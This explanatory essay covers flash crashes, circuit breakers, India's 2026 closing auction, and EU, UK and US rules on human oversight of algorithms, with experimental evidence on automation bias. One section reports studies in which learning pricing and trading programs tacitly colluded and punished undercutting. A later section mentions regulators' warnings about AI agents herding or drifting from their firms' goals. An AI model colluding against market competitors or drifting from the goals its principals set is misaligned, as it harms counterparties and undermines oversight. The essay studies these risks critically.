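The order of events makes it hard to blame the large seller alone. Its program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, at roughly 2,700 a minute. It sold the other 40,000 by 2:51, at roughly 6,700 a minute, while prices were rising. If the program alone had been enough to push the market down, faster selling should have kept it down. The official account can still be right if the main problem at 2:45 was a shortage of buyers, because many buyers came back after the pause.

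Kirilenko, Kyle, Samadi and Tuzun concluded in a 2017 paper, using the exchange's records of individual traders, that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by trading much as they did on any other day. These traders bought small amounts and resold them within minutes, which works when other buyers are waiting.

*High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012) reviews several rival explanations of the crash. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara argued that orders had become increasingly one-sided beforehand, a sign that market makers were losing money to better-informed traders and might soon leave. They measured this with an indicator called VPIN. Other researchers later objected that VPIN peaked only after the crash, which would make it useless as a warning. Cespa and Foucault proposed a feedback loop in which dealers in shares and dealers in futures learn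 from each other's prices. If trading in one market thins out, its price becomes less informative, so dealers in the other become less certain and trade less too.

In 2015 American authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, with spoofing the E-mini market. He pleaded guilty the following year. On the day of the crash his program placed large fake sell orders, but he switched it off about five minutes before the pause, so it was not running during the steepest part of the fall. He may have helped make buyers nervous, but he can hardly have caused the crash alone.

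Researchers can use simulations to test what would happen without high-frequency traders, which they can't do with historical data. *Rock around the Clock* (2014) simulated a market with and without these traders, counting a flash crash whenever the price fell by at least 5% and recovered within 30 minutes. Flash crashes occurred only when high-frequency traders were present. This supports the view that fast trading makes crashes possible, but the result depends on the rules the researchers gave the simulated traders.

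Most of these explanations are compatible. A nervous, one-sided market, a large and careless sale, and the withdrawal of buyers could all have been necessary, and we can't tell from a single event what would have happened without one of them. However, sudden falls don't require a $4.1 billion seller. Researchers have studied 18,520 "mini flash crashes", in which the price of a single share typically moved by more than 0.8% in under 1.5 seconds.

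### Circuit breakers

The 2010 crash did not trigger a market-wide trading halt, because the rule then in force required a 10% fall in the Dow. The SEC approved tighter rules afterwards. Circuit breakers now automatically stop trading in a single share or in the whole American share market.

| What it covers | Trigger | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| One share | Price reaches the edge of a band around its average over the past five minutes, usually 5% either way for large companies and 10% for others | No trades outside the band, and a five-minute pause if the price stays at the edge for 15 seconds |
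| Whole market, level 1 | S&P 500 down 7% from the previous close | 15-minute halt |
| Whole market, level 2 | S&P 500 down 13% | 15-minute halt |
| Whole market, level 3 | S&P 500 down 20% | Trading ends for the day |

The bands are wider for very cheap shares and for some others near the close. Levels 1 and 2 stop applying at 3:25 p.m.

If a large company's shares have averaged 100 over the past five minutes, they can trade only between 95 and 105. This blocks a sudden drop to a penny. But the band moves with the average, so the shares could slide from 100 to 85 over an hour without a pause. A similar slow fall in the whole index would trigger the market-wide rule, because that rule is based on the change from the previous day's close.

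A halt gives people time to find out what is happening and gives buyers time to return. The futures exchange's five-second pause in 2010 gave buyers that time. IFM (2011), an educational body for the futures industry, explains that traders could enter, change and cancel orders during the pause, but the exchange would not execute any. A program could therefore offer to buy without the risk that its order would be filled at once as prices fell. The pause also kept the price from triggering more automatic sell orders, like those in the example of the five firms.

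CME Group (2010) credited the five-second pause with "ultimately leading to the market rally". The exchange was praising its own control, but the timing supports the claim, since the low came at the moment of the pause. Five seconds is long enough for programs to place new orders but far too short for a person to investigate. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee to the regulators agreed that the pause had worked well but thought it might be too short if important news were moving the market.

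Halts can also increase selling. Suppose an investor has to sell by the end of the day, the index is down 6%, and trading will stop if it reaches 7%. Prices may be lower when trading resumes, so the investor has a reason to sell immediately. If many investors reason this way, their selling triggers the halt they fear. Economists call this the magnet effect.

From January 2016, a 5% fall in China's main share index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. The market hit both limits on 4 January and again on 7 January, when the index's loss grew from 5% to 7% within about two minutes of reopening. Because the thresholds were only two points apart, anyone who still wanted to sell after the first halt had to act before the second one closed the market. The regulator suspended the rule after the 7 January closure.

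In the United States the first two thresholds are six points apart, at 7% and 13%. The S&P 500 fell by 7% on four days in March 2020 but did not reach 13% on any of them. An industry working group led by the New York Stock Exchange concluded that the halts had calmed the market. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because nobody knows how far prices would have fallen without a halt. The Chinese evidence has a similar weakness, since a market about to fall by 7% has to pass 5% first, even if nobody is rushing to sell before a halt.

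Trading pauses in single shares can cause trouble when many happen at once. On 24 August 2015 there were 1,278 in 471 American shares and funds. Many of these funds hold baskets of shares, and a market maker can't work out what a basket is worth while some of its shares aren't trading. Market makers therefore had less reason to buy the funds, and the funds' prices fell well below the value of their holdings.

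The evidence favours short halts with thresholds set far apart, but it doesn't show that a halt can stop people from selling when they have good reason to.

### India's closing auction

On 3 August 2026, India changed how it sets the closing price of shares that have futures and options. That price had been the average price of trades in the last half hour, weighted by volume. Under the new system, regular trading in these shares ended at 3:15 p.m. and a 20-minute auction followed. Exchanges collected buy and sell orders and chose the price at which the most shares could change hands. SEBI, India's markets regulator, wanted a fairer closing price and a more efficient way to trade large orders.

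On the first day the Nifty, the main index of the National Stock Exchange (NSE), rose about 201 points between 3:28 and 3:30, Outlook Business reported, a gain of 0.8%. The index closed up 1.6%, while the Sensex, the main index of the rival exchange BSE, closed up only 0.7%, according to VCCircle's *Nifty, Sensex diverge following launch of new auction mechanism* (2026). The gap was odd because the two indexes share many companies.

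Dealers blamed a shortage of sellers, according to TradingQnA's *NSE clarifies Closing Auction Session (CAS) worked as intended*. They said many brokers had told their traders to stop trading shares ahead of the auction, and few institutions such as pension funds were selling in it. Firms trading with their own money could therefore ask for much higher prices. Institutions that still had to buy could place only market orders in the last five minutes, so they had to accept whatever price the auction produced.

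Suppose institutions want ten lots at any price, and sellers offer four lots at 100, three at 101 and three at 103. The most lots can trade at 103, so everyone pays that price. If another institution had offered six lots at 100, all ten could have traded at 100. Few institutions used BSE's auction, so its prices stayed near those of regular trading. On the second day NSE had 99.4% of the auction turnover, according to *Nifty, Sensex Fall on New Closing Auction Volatility* (2026).

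SEBI examined the first two days' trades for attempts to influence the closing price. On 12 August its chairman said it had found no evidence of manipulation. He thought market participants were unfamiliar with the process and that trading systems built around the old average needed time to adapt. VCCircle's *SEBI sees no manipulation in stock closing auction, chief says* (2026) reported that the share of mutual funds taking part had already risen from 5–6% on the first day to 20–25%.

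*NSE chief blames algos for India closing auction turmoil* (Lai, 2026) reports that in October NSE's chief, Ashishkumar Chauhan, blamed algorithms for the turmoil and said that traders should retrain them instead of asking SEBI to change the auction. His explanation fits the dealers' account fairly well, because a program designed to sell evenly over the last half hour would have had nothing left to sell in the auction, or no instruction to take part. But Chauhan also had a reason to defend his exchange's auction, and NSE had made it easier for programs to trade there by accepting their market orders without penalty, though it rejected those orders in other sessions.

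*The Closing Auction Needs Attendance, Not a Rethink* (2026), by NISM, a training institute that SEBI founded, reached a conclusion close to the dealers'. It cites a study of London's closing auction, which was introduced in 2000 and struggled to find a price for less popular shares because traders stayed away, expecting others to do the same. NISM wants mutual funds to supply the missing orders. Some funds, for example, own shares and have sold futures on them as a hedge. When an auction has too many buyers, these funds could sell the shares and close the hedge at the same time.

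The strongest objection to the auction was that someone who owned many call options would gain from pushing the price up. A call option pays out if the share price ends above a fixed level. If that level is 100 and the share trades at 99.50 just before the auction, the option is about to expire worthless, but an auction price of 100.30 would make it pay 0.30 per share. In a half hour of steady trading, a 201-point jump in the last two minutes would have raised the old average by only about 13 points.

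SEBI (2026) announced in September that it would review how the auction affected these contracts, and it published new rules on 15 October. From 7 December 2026, expiring futures and options settle at the average price between 3:00 and 3:30, according to Prokerala's *SEBI's revised closing-auction rules to reshape F&O trading from Dec 7* (2026). Regular trading continues until 3:30, and the auction lasts ten minutes, with prices limited to within 3% of the average of the last quarter hour. The new rules reduce what anyone can gain from an unusual auction price, whether algorithms or absent sellers caused it. This seems more reliable than hoping that every firm retrains its programs.

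### Programs that learn not to compete

India's regulator was looking for people who had tried to influence a price, but learning programs might keep prices in their own favour without anyone trying to. Suppose two programs are the only market makers in a bond. If both charge a half-spread of 2 cents, they split 100 trades and each earns $1.00. If both charge 3 cents, they split only 80 trades but each earns $1.20. A program that charges 2 cents while its rival charges 3 gets all 100 trades and earns $2.00.

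Undercutting therefore gains 80 cents at once. But if the rival then also charges 2 cents, the first program earns 20 cents less in every later round than before it undercut, so after four rounds it has lost the gain. Two human dealers could work this out and leave their quotes at 3 cents without speaking, which economists call tacit collusion.

A program can reach the same result by trial and error. Many studies use a method called Q-learning, in which the program keeps an estimate, Q, of how much each possible quote is worth in each situation. After every round it updates the estimate for the quote it used:

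new Q = Q + α × (profit + δ × best next Q − Q)

Here α (alpha) sets how fast the program learns, and δ (delta) sets how much future profits count. The "best next Q" is the program's highest estimate for the situation that follows. Suppose Q for charging 3 cents is 5.0, the profit is 1.2, the best next Q is 6.0, δ is 0.9 and α is 0.1. The new estimate is 5.0 + 0.1 × (1.2 + 5.4 − 5.0) = 5.16, so the program becomes a little more likely to charge 3 cents again.

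In 2020 the economists Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello published experiments in which such programs set prices for competing products. The programs could not communicate, and nobody had told them to cooperate, but they settled on prices above the competitive level. They had also learned to punish undercutting. When the researchers forced one to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to the higher level.

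Dou, Goldstein and Ji later simulated a financial market in which learning programs traded on private information. The programs earned more if they all traded cautiously, because large orders would have revealed their information through the price. They learned to trade cautiously in two ways. In markets with little random trading, they punished aggressive rivals, much as the pricing programs did. In noisier markets, they became cautious by mistake. A program would try a large order, lose money by bad luck, lower its estimate of what such orders earned and rarely try one again, so it never learned that they were profitable on average. Because all the programs learned in the same way, they all made this mistake and profited from it.

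These simulations are much simpler than real markets. They usually have a few programs that use the same learning method in a market whose rules never change, and the programs may need hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle on a strategy. In a real market, a new firm can enter and undercut everyone, and people change their programs long before the programs have finished learning. Real traders may also use methods that learn faster than simple Q-learning.

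The best evidence from outside simulations comes from petrol stations. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu found that where two German stations competed, profit margins rose only if both appeared to have adopted pricing software. They had to infer which stations used the software from how prices behaved. Petrol stations also have far fewer rivals than most share traders, so the finding would be most relevant to bonds and other products with few market makers.

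The law fits this behaviour badly because much of it depends on an agreement or an intention. US and EU competition law prohibits firms from agreeing or coordinating on prices, but generally lets each firm respond independently to prices it can see. The US ban on spoofing covers orders that a trader places intending to cancel them. A program has no intent in the ordinary sense, and the people who built it may have instructed it only to make a profit.

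The EU's Market Abuse Regulation is better suited to spoofing by a program, since it covers orders that send false or misleading signals, regardless of intent. It also covers orders that keep a price at an "artificial level". A regulator might try to apply this to two programs that charge 3 cents, but it would have to show that the normal price was 2 cents, and it might never have seen the programs compete.

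A more practical rule would require firms to test for the behaviour before they use a program. They could repeat the economists' test by making one copy of the program undercut another in a simulator and checking whether the second retaliates. A firm that skipped the test or ignored the result would break a clear duty, and nobody would need to prove what the program "intended".

The Dutch markets regulator, the AFM, takes a similar approach in *AI in Capital Markets* (April 2026). It warns that learning programs may settle into patterns that keep trading costs high without any agreement, and it holds firms fully accountable for the results. It says firms should be able to show that their safeguards still work after retraining, and should keep records of each model version, changes to the model's objective and human interventions. The AFM presents the study as the start of a debate, so these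 proposals are not yet rules. But it had already announced on 1 April that it would apply ESMA's expectations for algorithmic trading in its supervision, according to TradeInformer's *Dutch regulator AFM warns AI-driven trading raises manipulation risk, tightens algorithmic oversight* (2026).

### Herding by AI agents

Programs don't have to learn from each other to act alike. They may simply share a model or a source of news. Suppose 100 firms forecast the same price and their errors are equally large. If the errors are independent, they mostly cancel out, and the average forecast has an error only a tenth as large as a typical firm's. In general, the average error is smaller than a single firm's by this factor:

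√(ρ + (1 − ρ) / N)

N is the number of firms, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between their errors, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. With 100 firms and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 0.71. Adding more firms would barely lower it, because all the firms share half the variation in their errors. The correlation could be high if the firms' agents all rely on the same few language models.

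The AFM's example of programs reacting together is from April 2025, when a false post on X, from an account with about 1,100 followers, claimed that President Trump was considering a 90-day pause on tariffs. Within minutes the S&P 500 rose from a 4.7% loss to a 3.4% gain, then fell back when the White House denied the story. People read the rumour too, so it is impossible to tell from the price swing alone how much of the buying was automatic.

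On 1 April 2026 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee judged that firms were not yet using AI agents in ways that threatened the financial system, though the risk could rise quickly (Bruce, 2026, *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*). In June Breeden warned that agents responding to the same triggers could amplify price swings, especially if the agents' goals had drifted from those their firms had set. She did not expect a person to approve every action. The Bank is working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements on simulations to find out which features of an agent lead to herding.

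Breeden also raised the possibility of market-wide controls, such as circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a crash. She posed this as a question for research and did not propose a design. The AFM wants a debate about whether authorities need new powers when models disrupt a market together. It also suggests that every agent able to place orders should have a named person or company responsible for it, and that the same rules should apply to any agents it creates.

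A switch that stopped only AI agents could remove more buying than selling, a risk familiar from 2010. Suppose investors in a falling market want to sell 100 lots and buy 80, and agents account for 50 of the lots for sale and 60 of those wanted. Stopping the agents would leave 50 lots for sale and only 20 wanted, so the gap would grow from 20 lots to 30. Regulators would need to know which orders came from agents, and whether each was to buy or sell, before they could tell whether stopping them would help.

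Stopping a single faulty model would be safer if someone could identify it in time. Otherwise, a short halt for everyone is probably the better first step, because it stops the agents without removing one group of buyers while others keep trading. It would also give firms time to switch off their faulty programs before trading resumed.

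## Laws that require human oversight, and whether such oversight works

The European Union's AI Act classes some software for judges and some traffic systems as high-risk, which means people must be able to oversee them effectively. The Act also covers financial markets, but it does not class trading algorithms as high-risk, even though they act faster and with less human involvement than any tool judges use.

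### How the AI Act sorts courts, roads and markets

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* reproduces the Act's list of high-risk uses. These entries matter most here.

| Field | Entry in the list |
|---|---|
| Risk scores | Point 6(d): tools for law enforcement "for assessing the risk of a natural person offending or re-offending" |
| Courts | Point 8(a): tools "to assist a judicial authority in researching and interpreting facts and the law" |
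| Roads | Point 2: "safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic" and some utilities |
| Trading | None |

Point 8(a) also covers help "in applying the law to a concrete set of facts". Law enforcement in point 6 includes carrying out criminal penalties, so a reoffending score from a probation service would normally count. Point 6 covers only assessments "not solely" based on profiling, because since February 2025 the Act has banned anyone in the EU from using AI to predict that a person will commit a crime from a profile or personality traits alone. A simple points table may fall outside all of these rules if it doesn't count as AI.

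On 19 May 2026 the European Commission published draft guidelines on the high-risk categories, with the final version due by the end of the year, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026). The guidelines won't be binding. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) state that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively.

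The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* classifies its examples of court software by how directly they affect the judge's decision. Software that drafts the reasoning of a judgment is high-risk, as is software that finds similar cases and prepares text for the ruling. Sentencing tools like those in Malaysia and China would therefore probably be high-risk in Europe. Software that transcribes hearings, assigns cases by workload or searches a database by keyword is not high-risk. Neither is software that checks a finished draft for facts the judge overlooked, provided it doesn't suggest what the judge should conclude about them. A vendor can't avoid the rules by splitting a product into harmless-looking modules, since the Commission assesses them together.

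For roads, the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* uses a system that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights as an example of high-risk AI. Software that analyses traffic flow without triggering any changes is not high-risk. So an adaptive signal program would be high-risk if it counts as AI, while Google's Green Light, which sends suggestions to city engineers, would not. Leaving the final step to a person can therefore take traffic software out of the high-risk category, whereas court software stays in it even though a judge makes every decision. This difference makes some sense because bad advice to a judge can lead to someone losing their liberty, although engineers can also follow bad advice.

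The traffic-light example may not last. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* changed the European Union's definition of a safety component. A component now counts if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. Software intended solely for purposes such as "performance optimisation" or "service efficiency" has no safety function. A program designed to keep queues short looks like optimisation, and if it fails, the fixed yellow interval and the conflict monitor still prevent the most dangerous faults. The Commission could reply that gridlock blocks ambulances, a risk it mentions for another traffic system. In ERTICO's *TM2.0 calls for sector-specific engagement on AI Act guidelines*, a traffic-management industry group asks for practical guidance that reflects how such systems operate. That request seems fair while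 the example and the definition support different conclusions.

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Technical standards and national authorities weren't ready, so the July regulation postponed the rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Systems already on the market by then have to comply only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A court that installs drafting software in November 2027 could therefore use it for more than two and a half years before the requirements apply. The same deadline would apply if a court bought the same software, unchanged, in 2029.

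### What Article 14 asks of the overseer

Under Article 14 of the Act, which INNOQ's *Article 14* reproduces, developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The versions published by the European Commission and activeMind.legal list what the overseer must be able to do:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and watch for faults
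- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that leaves it in a safe state

The supplier of a system has to make oversight possible, and the organisation using it has to appoint people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A safe state for an adaptive traffic light might be a fixed timing plan, while a judge can delete a judgment drafted by software.

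Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each output. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

The Act requires effective oversight but sets no minimum for it, such as the share of errors an overseer should catch. It addresses automation bias by calling for overseers to remain aware of the problem. The July regulation also relaxed a separate duty on AI literacy. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level, but now only have to take measures to support its development.

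### Do financial rules justify leaving out trading?

In a consultation paper, the European Commission (2024) described the AI Act as complementing existing financial law and gave the example of trading algorithms, which have to comply with MiFID. Glah (2026) notes in *The AI Act is coming for your trading system* that trading algorithms may not stay off the Act's list of high-risk uses, because the list is reviewed every year. According to Linklaters' *MiFID II*, a trading system that counts as AI may also have to meet the Act's lighter transparency duties if it is meant to interact directly with people.

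The financial rules already require much of what Article 14 would add, including a kill switch, live monitoring and staff who understand the algorithms. They also require automatic blocks on bad orders, which a human overseer would be too slow to stop.

But existing regulation can't be the whole reason for the exclusion, because banks are heavily regulated too and the Act still lists AI that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk. A better reason is that a credit score can keep a particular person from getting a loan, while an order to buy 100 shares isn't a decision about any particular person. The Act's high-risk rules mainly protect health, safety and fundamental rights, which a trading loss rarely affects directly.

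The exclusion therefore seems justified for a single firm's errors. It is harder to defend for crashes that many firms' programs cause together, since those can harm people who never chose to trade. But classing each program as high-risk would not solve that problem, because the person overseeing one firm's program can't see what the others are about to do.

### Decisions based solely on automated processing

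An older European law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), applies whether or not a system counts as AI. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. If the decision relies on the contract or consent exception, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

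When a law covers only decisions made "solely" by computer, organisations have an incentive to add a person who merely approves what the computer proposes. In 2023 an appeal court in Amsterdam rejected such an arrangement at Uber. Staff had reviewed the automated fraud findings behind the company's dismissal of several drivers, but the court considered their part little more than symbolic. Trading firms have less to gain from a token approval, because trading can still count as algorithmic when people intervene, according to JD Supra's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading in the EU*.

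The Court of Justice narrowed another loophole in its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how such scores are calculated, but would not disclose how much weight it gave each factor. It argued that only the lender had made a decision.

The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. Under SCHUFA's interpretation, the customer would have had no way to learn the reasons, because only the lender would have had to explain the decision, and it did not know SCHUFA's formula.

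The ruling doesn't specify how heavily a lender must rely on a score before the score counts as the decision. A score in effect determines the outcome if banks refuse 98% of applicants below a cut-off, but this is much less clear if they refuse 60%, and the applicants they refuse might have been turned down anyway. Counting how often a person agrees with the computer is therefore not enough to show how heavily they rely on it, just as it wasn't for judges.

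In February 2025 the court also ruled on a case in which an Austrian company had refused a customer a phone contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. It held that the customer was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually used, and that a complex formula alone would not be enough. Eric Loomis, who faced a prison sentence, never received such an explanation of COMPAS.

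The Law Enforcement Directive, not the GDPR, covers the work of police, prosecutors and criminal courts in dealing with crime. Article 11 prohibits solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them, unless a law authorises such decisions and provides safeguards, including at least a right to human intervention. Consent is not an exception, which makes sense because a suspect in custody can hardly refuse freely. A country could still authorise automatic speeding fines if drivers could have a person review them.

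### Britain and the United States

Britain inherited the GDPR but loosened its rule on automated decisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations may now make significant decisions automatically in most cases, provided they inform the person and let them respond, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. The act defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement", so a token approval should not count as involvement. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful.

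This change puts more of the burden on the person affected, who has to notice a possible mistake, ask for a review and explain what went wrong. Drivers fined because of England's faulty speed cameras would have struggled to do this.

The United States has no general federal right to a human decision. Defendants rely mainly on constitutional due process, as Loomis did, or on state laws about particular tools. Idaho, for instance, requires the makers of pretrial risk tools to open their data and methods to the public and bars them from claiming trade secrets. In a 2025 memorandum, the White House budget office told federal agencies to ensure human oversight of high-impact AI, but the memorandum doesn't bind the courts.

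California's new privacy regulations define the person's role more precisely. From January 2027, businesses that use technology to replace human judgment in areas such as lending, housing and employment must give people notice and, with some exceptions, a way to opt out. Having a human reviewer exempts a business from these rules only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, examines it along with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. This test is much better than merely requiring a person to be present, but it doesn't apply to criminal courts or road authorities.

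### Green's argument against oversight rules

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) examines 41 policies of this kind and argues that they can make matters worse. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Governments use algorithms that make mistakes or treat people unfairly.
2. Lawmakers respond by requiring a person to oversee the results.
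3. This protects the public only if overseers can recognise bad results and correct them without spoiling good ones.
4. The evidence suggests that people generally can't do this.
5. The rule therefore leaves the algorithm's faults in place but makes it seem safe to use, and it lets agencies and vendors blame the overseer when something goes wrong.

In *Loomis*, for example, Wisconsin's Supreme Court had serious doubts about COMPAS but allowed judges to use it with warnings, assuming they would weigh the score properly. If judges can't do that, the warnings do more to keep COMPAS in use than to protect defendants.

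The first three steps are hard to dispute, though some algorithms are better than the people they assist. Whether the fourth holds depends on the task and on how much help the overseer gets. The fifth is partly a political claim, which experiments can't settle. A government that couldn't promise human oversight might drop a faulty tool, as Green would hope, but it might also run the tool without oversight.

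M. C. Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) argues that when an automated system fails, its human operator can take the blame even if they had little control over what happened, which protects the technology and its makers. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a control panel light suggested it was closed, because the light showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. Official accounts put much of the blame on the operators. Another case is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot had disconnected, so the pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude, which automation had given them little chance to practise.

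In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car in Arizona hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she was pushing a bicycle across a road. The software had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier but kept changing its classification of her, and Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking for times when the software was driving. The operator had been looking at a phone. Federal investigators blamed both the operator's distraction and Uber's poor safety management. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, while the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. The operator had a clear duty to watch the road, but Uber had given one person a tedious monitoring task that people are known to perform badly.

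### When an overseer helps

A little arithmetic shows how demanding the third step of Green's argument is. Let e be the share of the system's outputs that are wrong, d the share of those errors that the overseer corrects, and f the share of correct outputs that the overseer spoils. The final error rate is:

e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

Oversight lowers the error rate only if e × d is greater than (1 − e) × f.

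Suppose an overseer corrects 60% of a system's errors but makes 5% of its correct outputs wrong. If the system makes 200 errors in 1,000 decisions, the overseer corrects 120 and introduces 40 new ones, so the total falls to 120. If a better system makes only 50 errors, the same overseer corrects 30 but introduces about 48, so the total rises to 68. The overseer would reduce the better system's errors only if they spoiled fewer than about 3.2% of its correct outputs.

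*The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* points out that accurate systems gain people's trust, and that people who trust automation more are less likely to notice when it fails. It criticizes Article 14 for not seriously addressing this.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) reviewed 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. Combining them tended to help when people were better than the AI at the task and to hurt when the AI was better. These averages count every error equally, but an overseer who adds several small errors may still be worthwhile if they prevent one disaster. That is a good reason to have a person who can shut the system down.

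### What experiments on oversight have found

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act relies on human overseers to filter out discriminatory advice. Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested in 2025 whether overseers do this. About 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either an AI system designed to be fair or one that discriminated. Participants were about equally likely to follow either system, so human oversight did not filter out the unfair advice in this experiment.

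Training may not be enough either. Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI, six written cases with advice from a language model. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice for three of the cases. Those doctors averaged 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the other half. The trial was small, but it is a poor sign for a law that relies on overseers remaining aware of automation bias, since these doctors had learned far more about AI than they could have from a warning on a screen.

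Rosbach and colleagues (2025) found a much smaller effect than the mammogram study described earlier. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in images, first alone and then with AI advice. The advice improved the experts' estimates overall, but in 7% of cases they abandoned a correct assessment for the AI's wrong one. The two studies differed in the task, the quality of the advice and how they measured bias, so no single rate of automation bias applies everywhere.

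Overseers can also trust an algorithm too little. Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz (2023) had 180 radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without AI predictions. The AI was more accurate than about three-quarters of them, but seeing its predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average, partly because they gave the predictions too little weight. Judges may do the same, since Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that they often override risk scores.

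### Time, information, authority and feedback

Overseers need time to disagree with an algorithm, but they are often "on a tight schedule", Green told the Financial Times (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025). In the pathology experiment, time pressure did not make people follow wrong advice more often, but it seemed to make their mistakes larger when they did. An earlier experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) with 199 participants tested ways to slow people down, such as making them wait for the AI's suggestion or decide for themselves first. People relied less on wrong suggestions with these methods than with explanations. But participants liked the most effective designs least, so an organisation that listens only to its users may remove them.

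Independent information helps because overseers have little basis for disagreeing with a system if they see only the data it used. In the X-ray study, the patient's medical history improved the radiologists' diagnoses, even though the AI's predictions did not. This supports the advice that judges weigh facts a score leaves out. It also suggests that staff who check a camera's picture for a phone need more than that picture to find the system's errors.

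When people see an algorithm's advice also affects how they use it. In a study by Fogliato and colleagues (2022), 19 veterinary radiologists assessed X-rays, and some had to record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's. Those who did so agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and were less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. Requiring judges to record a provisional sentence first, as suggested earlier, would protect their independence but might also make them less willing to change their minds.

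The authority to overrule an algorithm is of little use if overruling it is difficult. In 2014 Poland introduced a program that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Clerks were allowed to change the result but did so in only 0.58% of cases. They reportedly lacked time and worried about having to justify changes to their superiors.

Beck, Eckman, Kern and Kreuter (2025) found a similar result in an experiment in which 2,784 participants checked an AI's suggestions for labelling images. When participants had to correct each error they flagged, they put in less effort and accepted more wrong suggestions. People who were sceptical of AI found errors more reliably. If reviewers can approve with a single click but must explain a refusal in writing, they will probably approve too often. China's alerts for unusual sentences carry the same risk. Asking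 for a short explanation in a random sample of approvals would at least reduce the difference in effort.

Feedback matters most when errors are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to find tools in cluttered pictures resembling airport X-rays. When half of the pictures contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. When only 1% did, they missed 30%. Overseeing a highly accurate system is like the 1% case, because there is almost never an error to find. Wolfe and colleagues later reduced the problem with short bursts of practice in which targets were common and people learned immediately whether they were right.

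### Testing the overseers

Defenders of oversight can use these results to answer Green. If people oversee badly under some conditions and better under others, an organisation can choose the better conditions and measure the result.

A camera programme, for example, could mix 200 pictures with known answers into each reviewer's work, including 100 that the software had wrongly flagged. A reviewer who rejects 60 of those 100 has a d of 60%, and the other 100 pictures give f. The programme could then calculate whether reviewers make the results better or worse, and test a different layout or a slower pace. Trading firms can stage a fault and time how long staff take to use the kill switch. Courts can't put fictional defendants on a real judge's list, but they can use old cases in training.

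This reply is closer to Green's position than it seems. Green proposes "institutional oversight", in which an agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that any planned human oversight works. The public would then be able to review and approve the proposal before the agency adopts it. The AI Act already requires suppliers to test high-risk systems, but it could also require public authorities to test their own overseers and publish the results. If the overseers fail, the authority shouldn't be able to cite them as a safeguard.

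Some tasks will remain unsuitable for individual oversight however well an organisation designs it. In finance, for example, Sarah Breeden has doubts about keeping a human in the loop for everything an AI agent does. In such cases a person can still set limits, stop the system and examine its record.

Removing people altogether can lead to far more errors. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan used a system called MiDAS to accuse people of unemployment fraud, often with no human involvement. The state later reviewed 22,427 of the fully automatic findings and found that 93% were wrong. Of about 31,000 findings in which a person had played some part, 44% were wrong. The two groups may have differed in other ways, so human involvement may not explain the whole gap. With an error rate of 44%, staff involvement was hardly an adequate safeguard.

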